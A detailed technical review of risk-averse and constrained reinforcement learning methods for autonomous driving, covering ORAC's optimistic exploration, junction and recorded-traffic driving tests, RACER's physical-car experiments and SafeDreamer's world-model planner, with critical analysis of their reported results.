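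Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. At a left turn, the car can't know whether an oncoming driver will speed up, however many turns it has practised. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. If the car has rarely tried creeping forward before turning, its critics will be unreliable about that action until it gets more experience. ORAC measures aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of quantiles within a critic, and epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between critics. It trains two cost critics in the maze and five in the other tasks, all on the same experience but from different random starting weights. Their predictions should converge where they have plenty of data.

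For each quantile, ORAC takes the low end of the critics' predictions:

optimistic quantile = average over the critics − β_C × standard deviation between the critics

Averaging these quantiles over the worst share α gives an optimistic CVaR. It is still risk-averse about random outcomes, because it uses only the costly end of the distribution, but it is optimistic about the cost of unfamiliar actions. ORAC also estimates reward optimistically, by adding β_R times the standard deviation of two reward critics to their average. McCarthy and colleagues set β_C to 2 in the maze and 1 elsewhere, and β_R to 3 in the maze and 4 elsewhere.

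The next step is to decide how heavily cost should count in the current state. ORAC starts from the multiplier λ that WCSAC has learned and adjusts it:

exploration weight = max(0, λ − [d − optimistic CVaR])

If λ is 2 and the limit is 5, an optimistic CVaR of 4 is 1 below the limit, so the weight falls from 2 to 1. If the optimistic CVaR is 7, the weight rises to 4. If it is 3 or below, the weight is 0 and the agent considers only reward when exploring.

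A large difference between the critics' estimates can therefore remove much of the caution. Suppose two critics estimate an action's CVaR as 4 and 12. The average is 8, which is well over the limit and would give a weight of 5. But the standard deviation is 4, so with β_C = 1 the optimistic CVaR is 4 and the weight is only 1.

The formula subtracts a cost from a multiplier, so its effect depends on the units of cost. In a driving task with a crash cost of 1 and a limit of 0.001, the adjustment would change the weight by about 1 at most. If λ were 50, ORAC would explore with nearly the same weight everywhere, and a designer would have to rescale the cost for the adjustment to matter.

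Finally, ORAC shifts the action. The policy produces a mean action μ and a variance Σ, and normally samples around that mean. ORAC calculates the gradient g, which is the direction in which a small change to the mean action would most increase

optimistic reward − exploration weight × optimistic CVaR

It then moves the mean in that direction:

exploratory mean = μ + δ × Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

For a single action such as acceleration, this is a move of δ standard deviations. If the policy's acceleration has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, then δ = 4 moves the mean to 0.4. The size of the move doesn't depend on how steep the gradient is, so a very inaccurate critic can shift exploration in the wrong direction, but not arbitrarily far. McCarthy and colleagues start δ at 4 and reduce it steadily to 0 during training.

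The agent uses the shifted policy only to collect experience. The unshifted policy, which engineers would deploy, learns from that experience through the ordinary WCSAC update, without the optimistic bounds. If an unfamiliar action turns out to be costly, the critics learn this from the attempt, their predictions move closer together, and the optimistic CVaR rises.

### The maze

McCarthy and colleagues demonstrate the problem and their solution in GuardedMaze, a small grid with two routes to a goal. The agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal, so the short route earns more. The short route passes a spot where a guard sometimes appears. Passing that spot incurs a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the agent can't observe in advance whether a guard is there. The long route always incurs a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5, and α is 0.05.

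If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route costs 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7 on average, which satisfies a limit on the average. But the guard is present in all of the worst 5% of episodes, so the CVaR is 20. At a guard probability of 10%, the average falls to 3.8 and the CVaR is still 20. A risk-averse agent should take the long route in both cases. (CVaR has a blind spot here too. If the guard appeared in fewer than 1 episode in 120, the worst 5% would average less than 5 and the short route would be acceptable.)

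The researchers trained each algorithm ten times at each guard probability. The table gives the share of runs that ended with the agent taking the long route.

| Guard probability | SAC-Lagrangian (limits average cost) | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

SAC-Lagrangian always took the short route, which a limit on average cost allows. In its failed runs, WCSAC could take neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long route's cost and never exploring enough to correct the estimate.

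Ten runs is a small sample. If the two algorithms were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives about a 9% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed at the 15% setting, and about a 7% chance at the 10% setting. Across both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the improvement in this maze is probably real.

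The evidence that ORAC also learns faster is weaker. At a guard probability of 15%, the reported averages are 230,000 steps for ORAC and 308,000 for WCSAC, but these count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the four failed runs, WCSAC averaged 180,000. At 10%, ORAC was faster even among successful runs, averaging about 204,000 steps compared with 250,000 for WCSAC.

In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner and did not explore the long route enough, so the researchers added a 1-point bonus in that corner for both algorithms to encourage exploration.

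### Robots and a building

Exploration is harder to guide with hand-placed hints in the two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In PointGoal1 a robot heads for a goal among fixed obstacles, and in PointButton1 it must press the correct button while some of the obstacles move. Each unsafe step, such as touching an obstacle, adds 1 to the cost, which is limited to 10 per 400-step episode. In CityLearn, the third environment, the agent manages a building's heating, cooling and battery for a simulated month. It is rewarded for drawing less electricity from the grid, and the cost measures how far the indoor temperature strays from its target. Power cuts happen at random regardless of what the agent does, so a good policy keeps the battery charged.

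The table shows averages over ten training runs, with the spread after the ± sign. CVaR is calculated at the α used in training.

| Task | α | WCSAC reward | ORAC reward | WCSAC CVaR | ORAC CVaR | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.5 | 10 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 | 10 |
| PointButton1 | 0.5 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 9.6 ± 3.5 | 10 |
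| PointButton1 | 0.25 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 12.7 ± 4.7 | 10 |
| CityLearn | 0.05 | −1,417.6 ± 118.9 | −1,299.3 ± 57.4 | 699.7 ± 38.7 | 702.8 ± 25.9 | 720 |

On the robot tasks, ORAC and WCSAC are hard to tell apart. If the spreads are standard deviations between runs, none of ORAC's advantages reaches two standard errors. The closest to that threshold is its lower CVaR on PointButton1 at α = 0.5, where ORAC meets the limit on average and WCSAC does not. At α = 0.25 on the same task, ORAC's CVaR of 12.7 is over the limit of 10 and slightly worse than WCSAC's. Its reward there is higher by 1.1, which is well within the variation between runs, although McCarthy and colleagues call it "significantly higher".

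The evidence from CityLearn is clearer. ORAC's reward is better by 118 points, or nearly three standard errors, at almost the same CVaR. ORAC also reduced the share of power-cut steps in which the temperature was out of range, from 0.70 ± 0.04 to 0.65 ± 0.03. However, the average CVaR is inside the limit by less than the spread, so some runs may have exceeded the limit.

Both risk-averse methods had far lower tail costs than SAC-Lagrangian, which averaged a cost of 25.4 on PointGoal1 and 29.4 on PointButton1 in its worst half of episodes. The comparison slightly favors them, because SAC-Lagrangian exceeded even the limit on average cost that it was supposed to meet, with averages of 15.5 and 19.7.

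The method of calculating CVaR made a bigger difference than optimism did. McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC with its original calculation exceeded the limit on both robot tasks, so they gave both algorithms a newer one that expresses CVaR as an ordinary average of the cost above a learned threshold. In a separate comparison over five runs, this change alone cut WCSAC's CVaR on PointButton1 from 25.8 ± 5.7 to 13.0 ± 4.4 at α = 0.5. In the maze, agents trained with the newer calculation never found the long route, so the researchers kept the original there.

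ORAC's results also depend on its settings. The researchers varied β_C and β_R on PointButton1 at α = 0.5, mostly with four runs per setting. The main setting gave a CVaR of 9.6, while the four alternatives gave CVaRs between 10.3 and 14.3, all above the limit. Changing the number of cost critics had no consistent effect: CVaR was 9.9 with two critics, 14.6 with three, 9.6 with five and 14.1 with eight. At α = 0.25, ORAC got its best result with eight critics, a CVaR of 8.2 and a reward of 12.7, while WCSAC had a CVaR of 12.0 and a reward of 6.7. This could be luck, since there were only four runs and no consistent pattern across the other numbers of critics.

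### Crashes during training

McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims only for a safe policy at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration. This is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. On a road, the optimistic cost estimate would be dangerous because it lowers the predicted risk most where the critics disagree, which tends to be in situations that the car has rarely met. The conservative critics described earlier overestimate the risk during exploration, so they learn less about unfamiliar actions.

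Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) studied this problem in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, using SMARTS, a driving simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent. The car had to overtake on a two-lane highway and make unprotected left turns at an intersection and a T-junction, both without traffic lights. Li and colleagues combined ORAC's exploration with a different type of quantile critic, so the experiments test the exploration method more than the complete algorithm.

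The COX-Q paper compares ORAC with COX-Q, which uses the same type of critic but constrains the exploratory shift. When the predicted cost is below the limit, COX-Q explores for reward alone. Above the limit, it removes any part of the shift that would raise the predicted cost or lower the predicted reward. It also shortens the shift if the full shift would push the expected cost over the limit.

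The table gives the number of collisions and road departures during about 512,000 training steps, then the results of 2,000 test drives. A drive timed out if the car had not reached its goal within 60 seconds.

| Scenario | Method | Unsafe events in training | Test collisions | Test time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,570 | 194 | 2 |
| Overtaking | ORAC variant | 3,215 | 97 | 887 |
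| Overtaking | COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 |
| Intersection | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,755 | 33 | 0 |
| Intersection | ORAC variant | 3,589 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,965 | 55 | 0 |
| T-junction | ORAC variant | 3,837 | 28 | 86 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 1,794 | 21 | 5 |

In training, the ORAC variant had about twice as many unsafe events as SAC-Lagrangian in every scenario, but in testing it had about half as many collisions. At the two junctions, the finished policy seems safer, since few drives timed out. In the overtaking scenario, however, 44% of drives timed out. Among the rest, 8.7% ended in a collision, compared with 9.7% for SAC-Lagrangian, so most of the apparent gain could come from cars that stayed behind instead of overtaking.

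COX-Q crashed far less in training and did about as well or better in testing. But Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario because training took a long time. The 2,000 drives measure one trained policy fairly precisely, but they don't show how much the result would change with another training run. Even the best policy in the overtaking scenario collided in nearly 5% of drives. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results there to simulated vehicles that change lanes instantly and without signalling.

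Optimism may also matter less than it appeared to in the maze. On Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, Li and colleagues found that agents performed about equally well with ORAC's exploration, with COX-Q's or with neither. They concluded that the main obstacle in tasks with rare costs is that critics underestimate the cost early in training. An optimistic bound makes this error worse by lowering the estimate further. They also warned that critics trained together may give overly similar estimates for unfamiliar actions, so the spread between those estimates would understate the agent's lack of data.

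Tetteh and Fleming tested another controller adapted from ORAC, with a fixed multiplier and a simpler exploratory shift, on four tasks in which a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed within a limit of 25 on every run in three tasks and on four of five runs in the other. On two of those tasks, the policies still met this cost limit when Tetteh and Fleming removed either the exploratory shift or the CVaR penalty.

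On four navigation tasks with many hazards, the same controller never met the limit. In one task its average cost was 20, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 204. SAC-Lagrangian and another standard method also failed on all four tasks. Tetteh and Fleming argue that a method can control the worst outcomes only if it can find policies that are often both safe and successful. In PointButton1, only 7% of their controller's test episodes stayed within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming used episodes more than twice as long as McCarthy and colleagues' and trained for a fifth as many steps, so their results don't contradict the earlier ones. City driving seems closer to the navigation tasks than to running under a speed limit, since the hazards lie along the route the car has to take.

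## Do policies trained under a risk limit collide less in driving tests?

In published simulator tests, policies trained to limit risk usually collide less than policies trained on reward alone, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the limit. A car can avoid collisions by waiting at a junction until time runs out, so a collision rate is hard to interpret without a completion rate. A new method can also look better than it is if the older method has a weaker neural network or a badly chosen penalty. All the methods tested below train mainly without a world model.

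### Junctions without traffic lights

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) report collision and completion rates for ARSAC, a method that limits average cost. They built a junction without traffic lights in Highway-Env, a simple driving simulator, and trained cars to turn left, turn right and go straight. Each drive starts with ten other vehicles, which predict positions two seconds ahead and give way according to the rules of the road. The trained car has 25 seconds to get through the junction.

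ARSAC adds a cost limit to soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm ORAC also builds on. The cost rises before any impact. At every step, the program projects all vehicles forward, assuming the others hold their speed and rate of turn, and enlarges their outlines by 20% to 50% to allow for errors. Each predicted overlap adds to the cost, and adds more if the car is moving fast. Two cost critics learn to predict the total cost, and ARSAC uses the higher prediction.

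A Lagrange multiplier then steers the policy towards low-cost actions. If the critics still predict a cost above 0.05 for the chosen action, the program adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps until the prediction falls below the limit. ARSAC also has an attention mechanism, a network component that learns which surrounding vehicles matter most and can handle any number of them in any order.

Leng and colleagues trained each method five times for 10,000 drives, although the captions of their training curves list three runs. They then tested each method on 500 drives per task. Two baselines use an extra reward penalty for passing within half a metre of another vehicle. The other two use a cost limit, which SAC-Lagrangian enforces with a multiplier and constrained policy optimization (CPO) enforces by restricting each policy update. In the table, collisions include leaving the road.

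| Method | Left turn: collided | Left turn: arrived | All tasks: collided | All tasks: arrived | All tasks: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 38.4% | 61.6% | 25.9% | 73.9% | 0.1% |
| PPO with reward penalty | 31.4% | 68.6% | 20.9% | 78.9% | 0.3% |
| SAC with reward penalty | 17.6% | 80.8% | 13.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 17.4% | 80.4% | 12.6% | 85.7% | 1.7% |
| ARSAC | 2.8% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 97.9% | 0.5% |

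ARSAC completed more drives than any baseline, so it did not avoid collisions by refusing to drive. On the left turn it averaged 8.5 m/s, slower than plain SAC's 12.3 m/s but close to the reward's target of 9 m/s. Leng and colleagues suggest that the baselines drove too fast because the reward deducts points at every step until the car arrives.

The choice of baselines is a bigger problem. SAC with a reward penalty and SAC-Lagrangian give the most direct comparison between a penalty and a limit, and their collision rates differ by only 1.1 percentage points, with a spread of about 4 points for each. None of the four baselines has ARSAC's attention mechanism either. Leng and colleagues tested the two parts of ARSAC separately, with these average collision rates:

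| | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Without the risk component | 15.2% | 4.3% |
| With the risk component | 7.6% | 1.6% |

Attention alone cut the collision rate from 15.2% to 4.3%. Adding the risk component to a network that already had attention cut it further to 1.6%. That is a reduction of nearly two-thirds, but much smaller than the nearly eightfold difference between SAC-Lagrangian and ARSAC.

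With the risk component but without attention, ARSAC had a collision rate of 7.6%, compared with 12.6% for SAC-Lagrangian. Both use a multiplier, so the multiplier may not be the most useful part of the risk component. One of the main remaining differences is ARSAC's step-by-step correction of actions. If the correction also ran during testing, some of the improvement came from changing the trained policy's actions and not from the policy itself. Leng and colleagues did not test ARSAC with the correction switched off.

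### A forecast of the next violation

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested constrained agents on recorded traffic, which is more varied than a single junction. Their method, SRPL (Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning), gives agents a forecast of the next violation. They wanted to know whether this helps agents that already have a cost limit, so they did not include an agent without one.

After each practice drive that ends in a collision or road departure, the program labels every earlier moment with the number of steps left before it happened. From these labels, a network learns to give the policy the probability of a collision or road departure in each of 30 intervals over the next 60 steps. Two cars at the same distance from a junction may get different warnings if one is approaching too fast to stop.

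Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the forecast to five constrained algorithms. They trained each version four times for 3.84 million steps and tested it on 1,000 unseen scenes from the same dataset. The table shows the average cost per drive and the share of drives that reached the destination, first without the forecast and then with it.

| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo arrivals | nuPlan cost | nuPlan arrivals |
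|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

The cost combines collisions with road departures, so it doesn't show how many drives ended in a crash. On Waymo, the forecast lowered the cost for four of the five algorithms. On nuPlan, it lowered the cost for three and more than doubled it for the other two. Only P3O improved on all four measures. The lowest cost any algorithm reached on either dataset was 1.15, while replaying the recorded human drives gave 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan.

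Cost and progress often rose or fell together. With the forecast, TRPO-PID reached its destination more often on nuPlan but had twice the cost. CPO had a lower cost on Waymo but reached its destination less often.

The trade-off between safety and progress is clearest for PPO-Lagrangian trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo. Adding the forecast cut its cost by 58%, from 3.49 to 1.45, but the average share of the route the car covered also fell, from 73% to 37%. Cost divided by that share fell only 18%, from 4.8 to 3.9. This measure is rough because route coverage varies widely between scenes, but it suggests that much of the apparent safety gain came from driving less. Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the forecast for safety-critical use because it consistently lowers cost, though another method might be a better choice when the car needs to reach its destination.

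Training on more varied traffic helped in some cases. CPO with the forecast had a cost of 0.86 on nuPlan after training on Waymo, compared with 1.33 after training on nuPlan itself, and it arrived more often. Waymo scenes average 85 vehicles, and nuPlan scenes average 52. OnCRPO without the forecast had a cost of 7.61 on Waymo after training on nuPlan, nearly three times its cost after training on Waymo.

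The forecast also helped with noisy sensors. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors to the laser readings and tested each agent on 500 Waymo scenes per noise level. The cost of ordinary CPO rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise, while CPO with the forecast stayed below 3 throughout. They found that the forecast made the policy's actions less sensitive to noise. However, the errors they added were independent, while fog or a dirty sensor can distort many readings in the same way at once.

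The forecast network takes 52 milliseconds to run, which the researchers describe as minimal. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, that would be about half the time available for each decision.

### Including the harm from a collision

Keswani and Bhattacharyya's cost does not depend on how serious a collision is. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead multiply the probability of each collision by the harm it would cause. Their agent, EthicAR, uses the same rewards as the agent in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* and a similar collision formula, and the two papers appear to describe the same system.

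EthicAR chooses a target speed, a position in the lane and a planning time of up to two seconds. A path planner turns these into a smooth path, which conventional controllers follow. For each nearby road user, the program estimates the probability and harm of a collision at each moment along the path and keeps the highest product of the two. This avoids counting the same collision more than once, but it can't give the probability of a collision over the whole manoeuvre.

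The harm estimate rises with a person's or vehicle's change in speed in a collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the formula gives a speed change of about 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and about 0.5 m/s for the car, so almost all of the estimated harm falls on the pedestrian.

The cost has three equally weighted parts: the average risk across all road users, the inequality between their risks, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. Li and Okhrin also trained a "selfish" version that counts only the risk to the car. Because the cost is close to zero at most moments, EthicAR uses prioritized replay, training more often on experiences that its critics predicted badly.

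Li and Okhrin trained their agents for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 Waymo scenes, with several random seeds, and tested them on 75 unseen scenes. One baseline's reward included the same cost as a penalty, so comparing against it tests the limit better than comparing against an agent that ignores risk. The table shows average risk, with the cost limit set to 0.6 for agents that have one. All rows except the first use the cost that counts every road user.

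| Training method | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Risk cost as a reward penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Cost limit without prioritized replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Cost limit with prioritized replay (EthicAR) | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The reward penalty alone accounts for about three-quarters of the total reduction in risk to others. Without prioritized replay, the cost limit did no better than the penalty. The full method reduced risk further, and tightening its limit from 1.0 to 0.6 lowered the risk to others from 0.099 to 0.071. Li and Okhrin tested three cost limits but only one penalty weight, so a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap.

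The agents learned to reduce these same risk values, so the values are weaker evidence than a count of collisions. Li and Okhrin do not report overall collision or completion rates. They describe four test scenes in detail, and the agent without a risk cost crashed in two of them while EthicAR crashed in none. In a third scene, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist instead of overtaking into a narrow gap beside oncoming traffic. That was probably the right choice, but an agent could also lower its risk by never overtaking. The agents earned similar average rewards in training, and the reward includes speed, progress and arrival, so EthicAR probably did not get its low risk by standing still.

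### Learning on a small physical car

A limit on average cost can still permit rare disasters, as the robot tests of WCSAC showed. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a small physical car to avoid its worst outcomes. RACER's critic networks predict a range of possible returns, and the policy maximises the average of the worst ones rather than obeying a cost limit. A rollover ends the drive and forfeits all later reward, so its return is among the worst.

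RACER also treats unfamiliar states as risky. It trains several critics separately and pools their predictions before calculating the worst-case average, so a serious crash predicted by only one critic can still largely determine the result. In one simulated rollover, only one critic predicted the danger. The mean prediction stayed high, but the worst-case average fell sharply.

The car starts with a low maximum speed, and RACER raises it only when the critics predict that higher speeds are worth the risk. The agent can then apply what it learned at low speed to slightly faster driving.

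Stachowicz and Levine trained a tenth-scale car on an outdoor figure-eight course with RACER and with ordinary SAC. RACER had two failures during training, neither above 2 m/s, while SAC had four, including two above 2 m/s. RACER also reached a higher speed, 3.32 m/s compared with 2.92 m/s. The failure counts are too small to show much. If both methods had the same underlying failure rate, six failures would split four to two or more unevenly about two times in three.

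The simulated tests provide stronger evidence. Stachowicz and Levine ran each method five times for 250,000 steps, on flat and bumpy ground. The table shows the average number of rollovers during training and the speed of the finished policy in metres per second.

| Method | Flat: rollovers | Flat: speed | Bumpy: rollovers | Bumpy: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
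| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without caution about the unfamiliar | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the gradual speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

RACER rolled over about a quarter as often as SAC and ended up driving faster, so its lower rollover rate did not come from driving slowly. The last two rows also compare RACER with strong alternatives. Removing its caution about unfamiliar states increased rollovers by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. The comparison with WCSAC is less convincing, because Stachowicz and Levine used the version that assumes a bell curve and found its training unstable.

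RACER's simulated tests have no traffic, and they count rollovers during training, not collisions by the finished policy. Stachowicz and Levine say RACER reduces failures but does not provide the safety constraint that a full-size car would need. A later study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), reports the share of collision-free drives separately for training and deployment. It includes reward-penalty and Lagrangian baselines, so readers can compare a limit with a penalty.

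Other researchers have since applied similar ideas to traffic. In *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several critics and used their disagreement to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. When the critics disagree strongly, the system favours the action from a separate safety filter over the policy's own. They report that it was safer than the baselines in simulated junction tests, with no loss of traffic efficiency. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines a risk limit with a world model.

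### Caution or optimism about the unfamiliar

RACER and ORAC both measure unfamiliarity by how much their critics' predictions differ, but they respond to it in opposite ways. For example, at an unfamiliar gap in traffic, one critic might predict no crashes while the other predicts a 20% chance of a crash with a 10-point penalty. Both methods consider the worst 10% of outcomes.

RACER pools the two predictions, which gives a 10% chance of a crash. The worst 10% of outcomes are then all crashes, so RACER treats the gap as a loss of 10 points. ORAC calculates a worst-case cost for each critic separately, here 0 and 10, which gives an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. With its usual setting outside the maze, ORAC subtracts one standard deviation from the average, so it explores as if the gap had no cost.

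ORAC's optimism makes sense in a simulator, where the agent can try the gap, crash and correct its estimate with little harm done. McCarthy and colleagues use it only during training. At the junctions in the SMARTS tests, the ORAC variant had more unsafe events than SAC-Lagrangian during training but fewer collisions afterwards.

RACER's choice makes sense when each failure can damage a vehicle or hurt someone, but it can limit exploration, which is how WCSAC got trapped in the maze. RACER avoids this by starting with slow driving, which is usually safe on an empty course, and expanding from there. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that the method needs some safe range of actions to start from. An unprotected left turn has no such easy starting point once the car has pulled out, because crossing the oncoming lane slowly keeps the car in the path of other vehicles for longer.

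Caution also makes sense when an agent can't collect more data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests this with a toy driving task in which the agent plans from a fixed dataset, so optimism wouldn't help it learn by trying a risky route. A short route earns more on average than a safe detour but leads to a crash in about 27% of drives. The paper compares two agents designed to avoid bad worst-case outcomes. One relies on a single best estimate of the crash risk and takes the short route when the data contain too few examples of the hazard. The other considers a range of plausible risks and never crashes, however little data it has.

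In *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, Nauman and Cygan (2025) combine optimism and pessimism in training, using an optimistic actor to explore and a pessimistic one to learn from the results. This improved learning on simulated walking and object-handling tasks, but they did not test it on driving.

*ROP-DARL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also pairs an optimistic actor with a pessimistic one, but for driving in traffic. Its optimism concerns what other road users will do, not how little data the agent has. A separate model predicts their possible paths and ranks them by risk. The optimistic actor uses all the predictions to find efficient actions, while the pessimistic actor considers only the high-risk ones. If an oncoming car will probably slow down but might speed up, the pessimistic actor plans for it to speed up. The method combines the two policies to balance speed and safety.

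ROP-DARL also uses an action mask, which blocks actions that a safety rule classifies as dangerous. A strict mask can make a poor policy look safe by blocking its mistakes, so Li and colleagues also tested the method with a looser mask. They report higher success rates and better safety in three interactive traffic scenarios, even with the looser mask. If success means reaching the goal without a crash, as it does in the ARSAC tests, a car could not have succeeded by waiting.

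## How does SafeDreamer get a safe policy from a learned world model?

SafeDreamer learns to predict what its sensors will show next, and how much reward and cost will follow. It uses those predictions to compare actions before taking them, or to train its policy on predicted experience. Weidong Huang, Jiaming Ji and colleagues designed it for tasks where the cost limit is close to zero. In *SafeDreamer*, they argue that Lagrangian methods without a world model often fail at such tasks, either exceeding the limit or meeting it without completing the task.

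SafeDreamer has three versions. OSRP (online safety-reward planning) searches for a safe plan before every action. OSRP-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to that search. BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning) trains an actor on experience predicted by the world model, and all the driving results come from this version.

### The world model

SafeDreamer takes most of its world model from DreamerV3, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

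SafeDreamer's encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a code of 48 variables with 48 possible values each. One image doesn't show how fast another car is moving or what has just gone out of view, so the model also keeps a memory called the recurrent state. At each step, it updates this memory using the previous memory, code and action. The code and the memory together make up the latent state.

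The model also learns to predict the next code from the memory alone, before the next image arrives. It can therefore run without a camera, by repeatedly predicting a code and updating the memory with a planned action. Decoders predict an observation and a reward from each latent state. SafeDreamer adds a cost decoder and a cost critic. At the stop line, the agent could run the model once with "pull out now" and once with "wait", and compare the costs that the decoder predicts.

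The model trains on stored sequences of 16 steps. Its training loss adds up the errors in the decoded observation, reward and cost, plus two terms for the gap between the predicted code and the code that the encoder produces once the image arrives:

loss = observation error + reward error + cost error + 0.5 × gap (adjusting the predictor) + 0.1 × gap (adjusting the encoder)

The gap is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The predictor has to learn what comes next, so its term has the larger weight. The encoder's term discourages codes full of unpredictable detail. If this term were too strong, the encoder could make its codes easy to predict by leaving out useful information, such as a distant car.

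The cost decoder and the cost critic together act as the collision-risk monitor. The decoder estimates the cost at each predicted step, and the critic accounts for the costs after it. SafeDreamer blends them by working backwards from the end of the rollout:

risk(sₜ) = cost(sₜ) + γ [(1 − w) V(sₜ₊₁) + w × risk(sₜ₊₁)]

Here V is the critic's prediction, γ is 0.997 and the blending weight w is 0.95. At the last predicted state, the risk is V. Suppose the decoder predicts no cost in any of 15 states, and the critic predicts 0 for the first 14 and 1 for the last. The blended risk at the start is about 0.49. It would be 0.96 if it relied only on the rollout and the final prediction (w = 1), and 0 if it relied only on the critic's prediction for the second state (w = 0).

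### Searching for a safe plan

OSRP uses the constrained cross-entropy method from *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018). The ordinary cross-entropy method draws random candidates, keeps the best ones and draws new candidates that resemble them. Some earlier versions for constrained problems discarded every candidate that broke the limit, which left nothing to learn from when all of them broke it. Wen and Topcu's method ranks candidates by how close they come to satisfying the constraint until enough of them satisfy it, then ranks them by the objective.

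Their candidates were complete policies. In OSRP, each candidate is a sequence of 15 actions. Before every action, the planner goes through the following loop:

1. Draw 500 action sequences from a bell curve for each of the next 15 actions.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and add up its predicted reward and cost.
3. Mark the sequences whose predicted cost passes the safety test.
4. If enough sequences pass, discard the others and rank the safe ones by predicted reward. If too few pass, keep them all and rank them by predicted cost, lowest first.
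5. Fit new bell curves to the top-ranked sequences and start again.

After six rounds, the planner draws one sequence from the final bell curves. The agent carries out only the first action, then plans again from the next observation. The planner therefore evaluates 3,000 sequences, with 45,000 predicted steps in total, for each decision. When the observations are lists of measurements instead of images, each round includes 25 more sequences from an actor trained to maximise only reward.

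At the stop line, sequences that keep the car waiting will usually pass the test, so the planner can choose the passing sequence with the highest predicted reward. If the car is already halfway across and an oncoming driver speeds up, every sequence may fail. The planner then ignores reward and looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, such as braking or clearing the lane. It always returns an action, however high the predicted cost, so it doesn't guarantee that the cost will stay within the limit.

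SafeDreamer draws the final sequence anew from the bell curves and does not put it through the safety test. This hardly matters if the top-ranked sequences are all similar, but if half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, their average steers straight at it. Later rounds often settle on one side, though nothing in the loop ensures this. Wen and Topcu proved that their method converges under certain conditions, but their proof covers its long-run behaviour, not its behaviour after six rounds with a learned model.

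### What a limit of 2 allows

The limit applies to a whole episode, but the planner looks only 15 steps ahead. It therefore assumes that the rest of the episode will be like those 15 steps:

(predicted cost over 15 steps ÷ 15) × episode length < limit

With a cost limit of 2 per 1,000-step episode, a 15-step plan can have a predicted cost of at most 2 × 15 ÷ 1,000 = 0.03. This could be a 3% chance of one unsafe step, or a predicted cost of 0.002 at every step.

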